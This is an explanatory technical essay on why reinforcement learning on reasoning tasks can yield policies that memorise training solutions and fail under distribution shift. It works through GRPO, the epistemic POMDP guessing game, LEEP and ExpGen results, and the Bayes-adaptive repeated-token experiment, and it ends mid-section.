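# Why reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks can memorise training solutions and fail when the task changes

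## How reinforcement learning trains a model to reason, and what memorisation means

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number (the reward) for how well it did, and changes so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. Developers use it to improve how large language models reason. The model writes out its working on a mathematics or programming problem, an automatic check marks the final answer right or wrong, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to right answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as the first successes of this kind of training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way without first giving it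 worked examples to imitate (a step called supervised fine-tuning). Its score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A score like that doesn't show whether the model has learned a general method or solutions that work for little beyond the training problems. Both can produce the same score until the problems change.

### The training loop

In a small example from Lambert, a model has to find the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. It lists the primes, adds them up and puts 77 in a box. A short program extracts the boxed number, compares it with the stored answer and returns a reward of 1. Any other number would have earned 0. This is a verifiable reward, meaning that an automatic check sets it, and it doesn't depend on the model's working.

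Guo and colleagues trained their model for 10,400 steps. At each step, they sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions and then updated the model. In total, they went through their question set about 1.6 times. Other runs, according to Lambert, repeat the same few problems for hundreds or thousands of passes. This gives the model much more opportunity to associate an answer with a particular question.

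Reinforcement learning takes its vocabulary from older work on games and robots. A state is the situation the learner is in, and an action is what it does next. For a language model, *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the text so far and the action as the next token (a word or a piece of one), which is added to that text. *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a whole reasoning step as one action. The policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible next token or step a probability. The return is the sum of the rewards collected between the prompt and the end of the answer, which is 0 or 1 if there is a single check at the end.

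Software can draw each token of an answer at random according to the policy's probabilities, or it can always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Training needs random sampling because greedy decoding would give the same answer every time, leaving nothing to compare. It also usually needs on-policy sampling, meaning that the answers come from the current policy, not an earlier version. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning a model on correct answers only, drawn from either the current model or the original one. Answers from the current model gave better results, but the advantage appeared only late in training, once the current model had diverged from the original.

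### From reward to update

Training tries to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Policy-gradient methods do this by raising the probability of sampled outputs in proportion to the reward they earned. The basic form is REINFORCE:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

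Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer sampled from the policy $\pi_\theta$, and $R$ is the reward. The last factor is the direction that moves the parameters to make $y$ more likely. The factor before it sets the size of the step and whether the step makes $y$ more or less likely. The baseline $b$, for example an average reward, reduces noise in the gradient estimate and leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on $y$.

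GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, takes its baseline from a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt. Each answer gets an advantage, which replaces $R-b$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The full method also limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy.

Suppose the model answers the primes question four times and gets 77, 78 (it counted 1 as a prime), 60 (it missed 17) and 58 (it missed 19). The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times, which average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes every token of the correct answer more likely, with weight 1.73, and every token of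 the wrong answers less likely, with weight 0.58, including the tokens in their many correct steps.

An answer that lists the primes and adds them gets +1.73, and an answer that gives 77 with no working would get the same, because this arithmetic doesn't depend on how the model arrived at 77.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show how the update from a group of $G$ answers depends on the number correct, $k$. The standard deviation of their rewards is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, and the update equals this standard deviation times the difference between the average direction of the correct answers and that of the wrong ones. The update is therefore zero when the answers are all correct or all wrong. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$, which is 0.32 for $p=0.25$ and four answers. Using the recorded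 solve rates of 215,608 problems, they estimate that 44% of groups of eight produce no update. The reward therefore does not reinforce a behaviour that never succeeds in the sampled answers, and it does not further correct a policy that always succeeds on its training prompts, however it succeeds.

Many runs also subtract a KL penalty, $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers sampled from the policy, and it is zero when the two models agree. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient $\beta$ of 0.04; Guo and colleagues used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Lambert notes that many reasoning runs now omit the penalty.

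Entropy is one measure of how varied a policy's answers are. It is the average surprise of the policy's choices, $-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\log\pi(a\mid s)]$. Four equally likely options give an entropy of 1.39, but if one option has 97% of the probability and the others have 1% each, entropy is 0.17. Petrenko and colleagues show that rewarding a likely action lowers entropy and rewarding an unlikely one raises it, so a model whose most likely answers are mostly right tends to lose entropy as it trains.

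The other measurement is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. It can distinguish between two policies that both have a pass@1 of 25%. If the first has a one-in-four chance on every problem, sixteen tries at each will solve about 99% of them ($1-0.75^{16}$). If the second always solves the same quarter of the problems and never the rest, sixteen tries will still solve 25%. An early paper, *DeepSeekMath*, found that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over many answers but not pass@k. It concluded that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and had not obviously added ability.

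### Four things called memorisation

The word "memorisation" covers at least four different things in this literature, and a model can show one without the others.

The simplest form of memorisation is a lookup from prompt to answer. The model meets "the sum of all primes less than 20" and outputs 77, and any reasoning in between has no effect on the answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that the usual objective permits this. If each training prompt has one fixed correct answer, some policy that always makes the same move in the same state earns the highest possible return. Trying a wrong path and backing out of it cannot earn more, and it uses up steps. A policy that has stored the training solutions is therefore already optimal. As a remedy, they propose Bayes-adaptive training, which keeps several candidate answers open. The theorem establishes only what the objective allows, so whether training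 actually produces such a policy has to be tested by experiment.

Memorisation can also mean that a model learns only a narrow set of solutions. A problem may have several correct solutions, and training may concentrate nearly all the probability on one of them, an effect called diversity collapse. That solution can be well reasoned, but the model has lost the alternatives it would need on a problem where that one does not work. Petrenko and colleagues describe training that narrows around solutions that were already likely under the starting model, which raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k.

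A model can also learn a real method but apply it only to problems that look familiar. For example, it might count the primes below 30 by testing each number, but write down a plausible total without testing when asked about the primes below 500. Reading its working on the easy cases would not reveal this, because it does use the method there.

The fourth sense is recall from pretraining, the earlier stage in which the model learns from a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. If that text includes a benchmark's problems and answers, reinforcement learning can raise the model's score by making it more likely to recall those answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines models' internals to find how verifiable rewards activate memorisation shortcuts. This recall is harder to detect than a lookup built during reinforcement learning, because the model may have memorised the answers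 to the test problems themselves.

### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between training problems and test problems. Problems of the same kind as the training set are in-distribution. Problems of another kind are out-of-distribution, and they can differ from the training set in several ways.

The mildest change is a new prompt that keeps the same rule but uses wording, names or symbols that did not appear in training. A harder instance uses the same method but takes more steps, as when the bound on a sum of primes goes from 20 to 500. A larger change is a task that requires a different method. There are too many primes below a trillion to list in an answer, so a model that has learned only to list and add them needs another approach.

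The gains from reinforcement learning depend on how the test problems differ from the training problems. *OMEGA* (2025), a benchmark that generates matched training and test problems in mathematics, found substantial gains on harder instances of known problem types, modest gains on problems that combined several learned skills, and negligible gains on problems that needed a new approach. Gains on harder instances also depend on the difficulty of the training problems. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) found that reinforcement learning helped on longer arithmetic problems when the training problems were longer than those used in supervised fine-tuning. Training at the same difficulty as in fine-tuning brought no out-of-distribution improvement.

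The usual safeguard in machine learning is a held-out test set, made by setting aside a random portion of the problems from one source and training on the rest. If the source doesn't repeat problems, this catches the crudest lookup, because the model has no stored answer to an unseen question. It measures none of the three shifts, because the held-out problems have the same style and range of difficulty as the training problems and can be solved by the same methods. The held-out score estimates the average reward under the training distribution $P$, while a shift replaces $P$ with some other distribution $Q$. Two policies that agree on every problem that can be drawn from $P$ can still disagree completely under $Q$. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats this as a matter of definition, since an objective computed from $P$ doesn't include performance on $Q$.

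*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) studied systems for medical imaging, language processing and clinical risk prediction, among others, and found that the same training procedure could produce models with equally good held-out scores that behaved very differently once deployed. The paper predates reasoning models, but the same logic applies to them.

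### Which policy does training produce?

All of this leads to one question. When several policies earn full training reward, what decides which of them training produces?

These policies earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine which one the model learns. Under GRPO without a KL penalty, the model keeps the first policy it reaches for which all the answers in each group get the same reward. The starting point and path of training therefore matter. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that on-policy reinforcement learning tends towards whichever policy that solves the task is closest in KL divergence to the starting model. If so, the policy it learns depends heavily on which solutions the starting model has already partly learned.

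Two experiments with controlled starting models support this. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters arithmetic problems in scrambled symbols, some best solved by working forwards and others by working backwards from the result. They fine-tuned one version on forward solutions, another on backward solutions and a third on a mixture. All three scored about 80% on short problems. They then received the same reinforcement learning on longer problems, and no new method appeared in any of them. The forward version levelled off at about 60% and the backward version at about 50%, while the mixed version passed 95% by matching the method to the problem.

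Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models from scratch on a puzzle game in which a key usually opens a chest, but a few chests have changed and need a hammer. After the key fails twice, switching to the hammer is more likely to work than trying the key again. The researchers tested nine of the game's 39 such pairings of obstacle and tool. They varied how often the starting model made the switch, then ran reinforcement learning 210 times. The model learned to switch on none of the nine pairings in 138 runs, on all nine in 53, and on only some in 19. Before training, they calculated the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. This number predicted the outcome well, and at about 35 groups a run had even odds of learning to switch. When the switch was rare enough, none of 90 runs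 learned it, but 15 of 20 did with four to eight times the training budget.

These experiments used toy tasks and small models, so they show that starting frequencies can determine the outcome, but not that they do so in a large model. The puzzle result is still encouraging about generalisation. The successful runs learned a general habit of trying the other tool, rather than learning the switch separately for each obstacle. In one run, the habit extended to an obstacle on which the model had never tried the other tool during training. The general habit was probably easier to learn because success on any obstacle strengthened it. When each prompt has a single answer and is repeated hundreds of times, a lookup from prompt to answer may be easier to learn.

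## The image-guessing game: why a policy that is best in training can be poor on new cases

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gave a theoretical argument, before reasoning models existed, that a policy can earn full reward in training and still perform poorly on new problems. The argument applies to reinforcement learning in general. It requires only a limited training set and a task that allows more than one attempt, and it holds even when the new problems come from the same distribution as the training problems.

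The paper's main example is a guessing game. An agent (the program that acts) sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must choose which of ten labels fits it. A right guess earns 0 and ends the round. A wrong guess earns −1, and the agent guesses again with the same picture.

The agent can learn the labels of the training pictures, so its best policy in training is to give the right label at once, which requires no memory or randomness. On a new picture, its first guess may be wrong, and the picture doesn't change after a wrong guess. A policy without memory or randomness will therefore repeat the mistake until the round ends.

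A policy that ruled out each wrong label after trying it would earn the same training reward as one that repeats its first guess, because both would label every training picture correctly on the first try. Standard algorithms still learn to repeat the first guess, because they treat the picture as a complete description of the situation and so search only for policies without memory or randomness.

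### Three labels

Suppose a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.5, a coat with probability 0.3 and a dress with probability 0.2. Suppose these probabilities are accurate, so that half of all such pictures are shirts.

An agent that keeps guessing "shirt" succeeds half the time on its first guess and otherwise never. Its expected number of guesses is infinite.

An agent that draws a fresh label each time, using the same three probabilities, eventually succeeds. A label with probability $p$ comes up after $1/p$ guesses on average, so the expected number of guesses is $0.5\times2+0.3\times3.33+0.2\times5=3$. The chance of success within three guesses is $0.5(1-0.5^3)+0.3(1-0.7^3)+0.2(1-0.8^3)$, or about 73%.

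The third agent rules out each label that fails. It treats each label as a hypothesis about what the game rewards, and the three probabilities are the agent's posterior. If "shirt" fails, the agent sets its probability to zero and rescales the other two to sum to one, so "coat" rises to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and "dress" to 0.4. The agent tries "coat" next and then, if that fails, "dress". It needs $0.5\times1+0.3\times2+0.2\times3=1.7$ guesses on average and never more than three.

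| Strategy | Right first time | Right within three | Expected guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the top label | 50% | 50% | infinite |
| Sample afresh in proportion to the probabilities | 38% | 73% | 3.0 |
| Sample afresh by the square-root rule | 36% | 73% | 2.9 |
| Eliminate, likeliest first | 50% | 100% | 1.7 |

First-guess accuracy, which is what an ordinary classification test measures, is the same for the best strategy and the worst.

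Ghosh and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is to eliminate labels in order of probability, starting with the most likely. Repeating a failed label only adds a penalty, so the only choice left is the order. Whenever a less likely label comes just before a more likely one, swapping them lowers the expected number of guesses. Trying the three labels from least to most likely would take 2.3 guesses on average.

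The square-root rule is the best that an agent without memory can do. If it picks label $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and the label is right with probability $p_i$, the expected number of guesses is $\sum_i p_i/\pi_i$. This is smallest when $\pi_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$, which here gives 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, more even than the original probabilities. Training on known pictures instead rewards putting all the probability on one label. If the agent did nearly the same on the new picture, with 98% on "shirt" and 1% on each of the others, the expected number of guesses would be about 50.

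### The guessing experiment

Ghosh and colleagues ran the game on FashionMNIST, a standard collection of small clothing pictures. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures, tested it on the collection's test set and stopped each round after 20 guesses. The agent used DQN, an algorithm that estimates the return of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. They gave the agent the outcome of every label on every training picture from the start, so that a lack of exploration could not explain any failure.

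They compared the DQN agent with two variants. One made the DQN agent's first guess and, if that was wrong, guessed at random. The other tried labels in order of the probability a classifier gave them, ruling out each wrong one. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the plain DQN agent did worst on the test pictures.

Suppose an agent's first guess is wrong on one new picture in five. If it keeps repeating that guess, it receives 20 penalties on each of those pictures, an average of 4 across all pictures. If it eliminates wrong guesses instead, it receives at most nine on each, an average of at most 1.8, and usually far fewer because the second or third guess is often right.

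The researchers wrote the elimination rule by hand, so their experiment tests how well the rule works on new pictures, but not whether training would find it.

### The epistemic POMDP

The general version of the argument starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a task in which the current state contains everything that matters for what happens next. In a partially observed MDP (POMDP), the agent sees only part of the state.

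The guessing game is an MDP because the picture determines the label. But many labelling rules agree on all 10,000 training pictures and disagree on new ones, and the agent cannot know which rule is correct. It can therefore see the whole picture without knowing how the game will respond to a guess. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an *epistemic* POMDP because the hidden part comes from the agent's limited knowledge.

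Formally, let $D$ be the training evidence and $P(M\mid D)$ the posterior over the tasks $M$ that might be the true one. Each episode begins with a random draw of one task from this posterior. The task stays fixed until the episode ends, and the agent observes the state but never $M$ itself. The value of a policy is its average return over the draw:

$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

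If the prior behind this posterior is right, the value equals the policy's expected return at test time, so the policy that solves the epistemic POMDP is the best possible one for generalising. That policy usually needs memory, because what has happened so far in the episode is evidence about $M$. The best policy without memory is usually stochastic.

In a blog post on the same work, *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, Ghosh (2021) describes the same failure in a maze that the agent sees in full from above. An agent that misjudges a turn walks into the wall, stays in place and walks into the wall again.

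The best policy for new cases can even be one that is second-best in every training case. In the paper's example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. It learns to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so reading the map works better there. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows works better in new zoos.

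The paper shows this with two small constructions. In the first, an action earns +1 per step in task A and −199 in task B, while doing nothing earns 0 (these figures are one instance of the general proof). If the task is A with 99% probability, always taking the action is 99% likely to be optimal. But it loses 1 point per step on average, while choosing at random between acting and doing nothing loses only half a point. In the second, two actions earn +1 and −2 in one task and the reverse in the other, and the two tasks are equally likely. Each action is the best one in one of the tasks but averages −0.5, so the agent should do nothing, even though that isn't the best choice in either task.

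An obvious remedy is to keep the policy random, for instance by adding a reward for entropy. For some goal-reaching problems, the paper shows that this yields the best memoryless policy under a particular posterior, but in general it can fail badly. Suppose the agent makes twenty left-or-right choices in a row, and the goal lies at either the far left or the far right. The best memoryless policy flips a coin at the first choice and then sticks to that side, which reaches the goal on half of its attempts. Randomness helps at the first choice, where the agent is unsure, but does harm at the other nineteen. A policy that also strays 10% of the time at each of those succeeds on only $0.5\times0.9^{19}$ of its attempts, or about 7%.

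### An ensemble that randomises where it disagrees

Nobody can compute the full posterior over tasks for a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues approximated it with four policies, each trained on its own random sample of the training levels. Their method, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), trains each policy with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. A KL penalty discourages each policy from diverging from the combined policy.

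LEEP combines the policies by taking the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, then rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose three policies give 90% to turning left and the fourth gives 90% to turning right. Averaging them would give left 70%, whereas LEEP gives it 50%. If all four give left 90%, so does LEEP. The combined policy has no memory, so it can't rule out wrong guesses it has already made, but it can avoid repeating the same one for ever.

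The test was Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with levels generated by a program. Agents trained on 200 levels of a game and then played levels from its full range. The comparison used four games chosen for their large gaps between training and test scores. LEEP clearly beat PPO with an entropy bonus on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it on BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's test score, unlike LEEP's, fell during training to below that of the random policy it had started from.

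Rahme (2022), one of the paper's two lead authors, compares versions of the method in a doctoral thesis, *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*. In Maze, where a solved level is worth 10 points, ensembles of one, two, four and eight policies scored 5.11, 5.85, 6.53 and 6.91 on the test levels. Every policy got the same number of updates, so the larger ensembles also needed more play in training. Removing the KL penalty from the four-policy version cut its score from 6.53 to 5.78 in Maze and from 4.16 to 1.57 in BigFish. In Heist the drop, from 3.73 to 3.3, was within the variation between runs.

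### Later tests

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, ran LEEP on all 16 games, with 200 training levels and 25 million steps of play. LEEP beat PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and BigFish and scored lower on the other 13 games, though several of those differences were small. They also tested their own method, ExpGen. The table gives average scores for seven of the games. Scores are comparable only within a row.

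| Game | PPO, new levels | LEEP, new levels | ExpGen, new levels | PPO, training levels | LEEP, training levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 | 29.0 | 5.3 |
| BossFight | 7.4 | 0.5 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 0.3 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 11.3 | 1.9 |

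LEEP did worst in StarPilot, BossFight and Miner, but it hardly learned the training levels in those games either, so these were not failures to generalise. It may have learned so little because its four policies split the amount of play that PPO uses to train one. These results are evidence against LEEP as a practical method more than against the argument behind it.

When the members of its ensemble disagree, LEEP acts more or less at random, which is a slow way to search a maze. ExpGen also uses an ensemble, but when its members disagree, it hands control for a few steps to a separate policy trained only to visit as many different situations as it can. In Maze, this exploring policy scored 1.7% lower on new levels than on its 200 training levels, while the gap for a policy trained on the game's reward was 38.8%. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that a reward leads to one specific behaviour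 per level, which is easy to memorise, while exploration is too varied to memorise easily.

A different method worked better in other games. In BigFish, a method that trains the agent to ignore irrelevant visual details scored 18.5, against 6.0 for ExpGen. The main problem in that game seems to be misreading the picture, and preventing the first mistake helps more than recovering from it.

Giving the agent a memory is not enough to make it do well on new cases. Rahme added a network that read the episode so far and passed a summary of it to the policy. The network learned to identify the training level with more than 99% accuracy, but the policy did no better than PPO on new levels. Zisselman and colleagues hid the walls and the goal of the maze, so an agent with memory had to find its way by bumping into things. It solved 85% of its 128 training mazes but did about as well as a random policy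 on new ones. It had apparently used its memory to work out which training maze it was in, then followed the route it had memorised for that maze.

### What the argument assumes

The agent can rule out a label only if it knows that guessing it failed. In the guessing game it knows this because the round continues after a wrong guess and ends after a right one. If the agent had only one guess, its chance of success would be $\sum_i p_i\pi_i$, and the best policy would be to always guess the most likely label. This is ordinary classification, where the policy that is best in training causes none of these problems. The same is true if the agent can guess many times but only the last guess counts and it never learns whether any guess was right.

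The argument also depends on mistakes doing little harm. In the game, a wrong label loses one point and the picture stays in place. Zisselman and colleagues warn that exploring at test time can lead to disaster when some actions can't be undone.

Elimination works even when the agent's probabilities are wrong, because the list of labels is short. If the true chances in the three-label example were the reverse of what the agent believed, elimination would take 2.3 guesses on average instead of 1.7, and would still always succeed within three. With thousands of possible answers, one failure rules out very little unless it also counts against many related answers. The same difficulty arises when Bayes-adaptive training applies elimination to language models.

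## The repeated-token task: full training reward and failure on a new prompt

Ghosh and colleagues wrote the elimination rule in the clothing game by hand. Zhang and colleagues wanted training itself to produce such behaviour, and they began with a task small enough to work through on paper. The policy writes using only the tokens 0, 1 and 2. The prompt is one of these tokens, and the policy earns a reward of 1 if it writes that token three times in a row within 29 steps. On prompt 0, for example, it has to write 000 somewhere in its output. Training used only prompts 0 and 1, and the test used prompt 2.

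The researchers compared REINFORCE with their own algorithm, BARL (Bayes-Adaptive RL for LLM Reasoning). BARL is also a policy-gradient method, but it replaces the actual task's reward with an average of the rewards from a list of candidate tasks. REINFORCE quickly learned to earn full reward on prompts 0 and 1 but failed on prompt 2. BARL learned to succeed on prompt 2 as well. It learned faster and scored higher when its list held only 000, 111 and 222 than when it held all 27 possible triplets.

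Each point on the published curves averages 50 completions, and the researchers repeated the training three times. That is enough to show a large difference between the methods, but it gives little evidence of how often REINFORCE might have found a better policy by luck. If that happened in one run in five, a set of three runs would include no such case about half the time.

A policy that picks every token at random writes 222 somewhere in 29 tokens about 52% of the time, and the same is true of 000 and 111. REINFORCE therefore has plenty of successes to learn from at the start, so a lack of exploration can't explain its failure. A policy that scores below 52% on prompt 2 does worse than one with no training.

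In training, token 2 is never part of a rewarded triplet and only interrupts runs of the correct token, so the updates on both training prompts tend to make it less likely. Because the network uses the same parameters for every prompt, some of this change may carry over to prompt 2, which would make the policy less likely to write the one triplet that earns reward there.

### Three policies with the same training reward

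At least three quite different policies earn full reward on prompts 0 and 1.

The first is a lookup table that writes 000 on prompt 0 and 111 on prompt 1. It has no entry for prompt 2, so its output there depends on incidental details of the network. Suppose it reuses its entry for prompt 0 and keeps writing 000.

The second policy copies the prompt token three times. On the training prompts, its output is identical to the lookup table's.

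The third policy ignores the prompt and writes a sequence that contains every triplet. Here is one:

00010020110120210221112122200

The sequence has 29 tokens, the fewest that can contain all 27 different triplets, because the first triplet takes three tokens and each further token completes one more. This explains the task's odd time limit, which is just long enough for a policy to try every triplet once.

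| Policy | Reward on prompt 0 | Reward on prompt 1 | Reward on prompt 2 | Tokens needed on prompts 0, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3, 3, never |
| Copy the prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Write all 27 triplets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3, 22, 27 |

Only the lookup table fails on prompt 2, and the training reward does not penalise this failure. With the average reward as the baseline, the updates stop once every sample succeeds, so training keeps whichever policy it reaches first.

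A reward for speed would not help. If the reward shrank by 5% with every token written, the lookup table and the copying policy would both earn $0.95^3$, or 0.86, on each training prompt. The policy that writes all the triplets would earn only $0.95^{22}$, or 0.32, on prompt 1. The discount would therefore discourage one of the two policies that generalise, without favouring the other, copying, over the lookup table.

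A person would probably guess the copying rule after two examples because people come to the task preferring simple rules, even though the examples fit "2 gives 000" and "2 gives 111" just as well. A language model trained on a lot of text would probably have a similar preference, because text is full of repetition. A network trained on only three symbols has had no chance to learn one. The result therefore fits the earlier experiments with controlled starting models, in which what reinforcement learning could find depended on the starting model, but it doesn't show that a pretrained model would fail at copying.

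### Averaging over candidate tasks

BARL changes the objective so that the lookup table no longer earns the maximum. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards of the task at hand. In the Bayes-adaptive objective, the policy doesn't know which task it is in, and each step earns the average reward over the tasks that are still possible. Zhang and colleagues set the two side by side:

$$J_{\text{Markov}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

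$$J_{\text{Bayes}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M\mid h_t)}\big[r_M(s_t,a_t)\big]\Big]$$

Here $M$ is a candidate task, $r_M$ is the reward that task would give, and $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, including the rewards received so far. $p(M\mid h_t)$ is the posterior, which changes during the episode. The objective has the same basis as the epistemic POMDP of the clothing game.

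In the repeated-token task, a hypothesis is a triplet that might earn the reward. Suppose the list holds $n$ triplets and gives each the same probability at the start. BARL lowers the weight of a hypothesis whenever the reward it predicted differs from the reward that came. A hypothesis with starting weight $p_i$ has, at step $t$, a weight proportional to

$$p_i\prod_{t'<t}\exp\big(-\lambda\,|r_{t'}-r_{M_i}(s_{t'},a_{t'})|\big)$$

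where $\lambda$ sets how harshly a wrong prediction counts. If the policy writes 000 and receives nothing, the hypothesis "000 earns the reward" predicted 1 where the outcome was 0, and its weight falls by a factor of $e^{-\lambda}$. With $\lambda=5$ that leaves 0.7% of it. With a very large $\lambda$ it leaves nothing, and the rule becomes the elimination rule of the clothing game. The other hypotheses predicted 0 and keep their weight.

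Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ triplets are still untried, and each has a probability of $1/k$ of being correct. In this task, BARL gives the policy an expected reward of $1/k$ for completing one of them, and 0 for completing a triplet that has already failed or was never on the list.

The chance that the policy has not succeeded before this point is $k/n$. Seen from the start of the episode, every new triplet therefore adds $(k/n)(1/k)=1/n$. The total comes to

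$$J_{\text{Bayes}}=\frac{\text{number of different listed triplets written}}{n}$$

With the short list, a policy that writes only zeros scores 1/3. A policy that writes 000 and then 111 scores 2/3, and one that goes on to 222 scores 1. Each new guess after a failure now adds 1/3 to the score, as much as the first guess.

### A list of 27 and a list of three

The two lists make very different demands on the policy, as their scores for the same outputs show.

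| Output over 29 steps | Score with 3 candidates | Score with 27 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros throughout | 1/3 | 1/27 |
| 000, then ones to the end | 2/3 | 4/27 |
| 000111, then twos to the end | 1 | 7/27 |
| The 29-token sequence above | 1 | 1 |

With three candidate triplets, the policy needs at most nine of its 29 tokens for a perfect score, and it can write the triplets in any order. With 27 candidates, it needs all 29 tokens and can't repeat a triplet. About ten million of the roughly $6.9\times10^{13}$ possible sequences contain every triplet, or one in 6.8 million. The policy also has to keep track of what it has written, since the right next token depends on which triplets it has already used. As these differences would suggest, BARL learned faster with the short list.

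However, the short list contains more information about the task. It restricts the answer to one repeated token, which is most of what there is to learn. If the rule changed so that prompt 2 required 201, the policy trained on 27 triplets could still succeed, but nothing in its training would lead the policy trained on three to write 201. The list must be long enough to include the right answer and short enough for the policy to get through it in time.

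A policy can also have a high average score over a list and still fail on the test prompt. One that writes every triplet except 222 scores 26/27, or 96%, on the long list and zero on prompt 2.

### What the theorems establish

Zhang and colleagues explain the failure of REINFORCE with two theorems about what they call Markovian reinforcement learning, in which the policy depends on the past only through the current state. Their Theorem 4.1 is that an optimal policy in this setting can be deterministic and never reflect, meaning that it never rethinks and corrects errors partway through an answer.

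A policy that can already produce the right step earns no extra reward by trying a wrong one first. But other policies can also be optimal. For example, the 29-token sequence earns full training reward even though it completes 19 other triplets before it reaches 111. The theorem therefore removes one reason to expect reflection but does not rule it out.

The theorem also applies to reward alone, whereas many training runs include a KL penalty. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. Two correct answers have the same reward, so they keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. If the reference model wrote a direct correct solution 10% of the time and a correct solution with a corrected mistake 5% of the time, the best policy would still write the direct one twice as often.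 The best policy therefore keeps the reflection in the reference model's correct answers.

Theorem 4.3 covers tasks where the policy can't know the right step in advance. It describes a binary tree of depth $d$ in which a policy that depends only on its current position has to guess $d-1$ left or right turns, so it succeeds with probability $1/2^{d-1}$, or one in 512 at a depth of 10. A policy that adapts to what it has observed always succeeds.

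In *ECHO*, Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026) prove the same gap with a simpler construction, which makes the source of the advantage easier to see. The environment holds a hidden string of $d$ random bits, and the agent wins if it sees them all. On the first turn, choosing 0 reveals the first bit. On every later turn, the environment reveals the next bit only if the agent chooses the bit it has just seen.

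An agent that uses the evidence repeats the last bit each time and always wins. An agent that knows only the turn number can get the first turn right by always choosing 0, but it has to guess on the other $d-1$ turns. Because the bits are random, each guess has a one-in-two chance of being right, whatever probabilities the agent uses, so its chance of winning is $(1/2)^{d-1}$.

The successful agent in this construction does nothing that looks like reflection. It never makes a mistake, and it couldn't recover from one, because a wrong choice would use up a turn it needs. It succeeds by copying the last observation, without computing a posterior. The exponential gap measures the value of using evidence, and whether backtracking is a good way to use evidence depends on the task.

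As in the clothing game, the adaptive agent's advantage depends on feedback during the attempt. With ten bits and no feedback until the end, it would also have a 1 in 512 chance of succeeding.

### The list already contains 222

The experiment matches the theorems well, but there are two reasons to doubt that it proves the explanation. Both concern what BARL received that REINFORCE did not.

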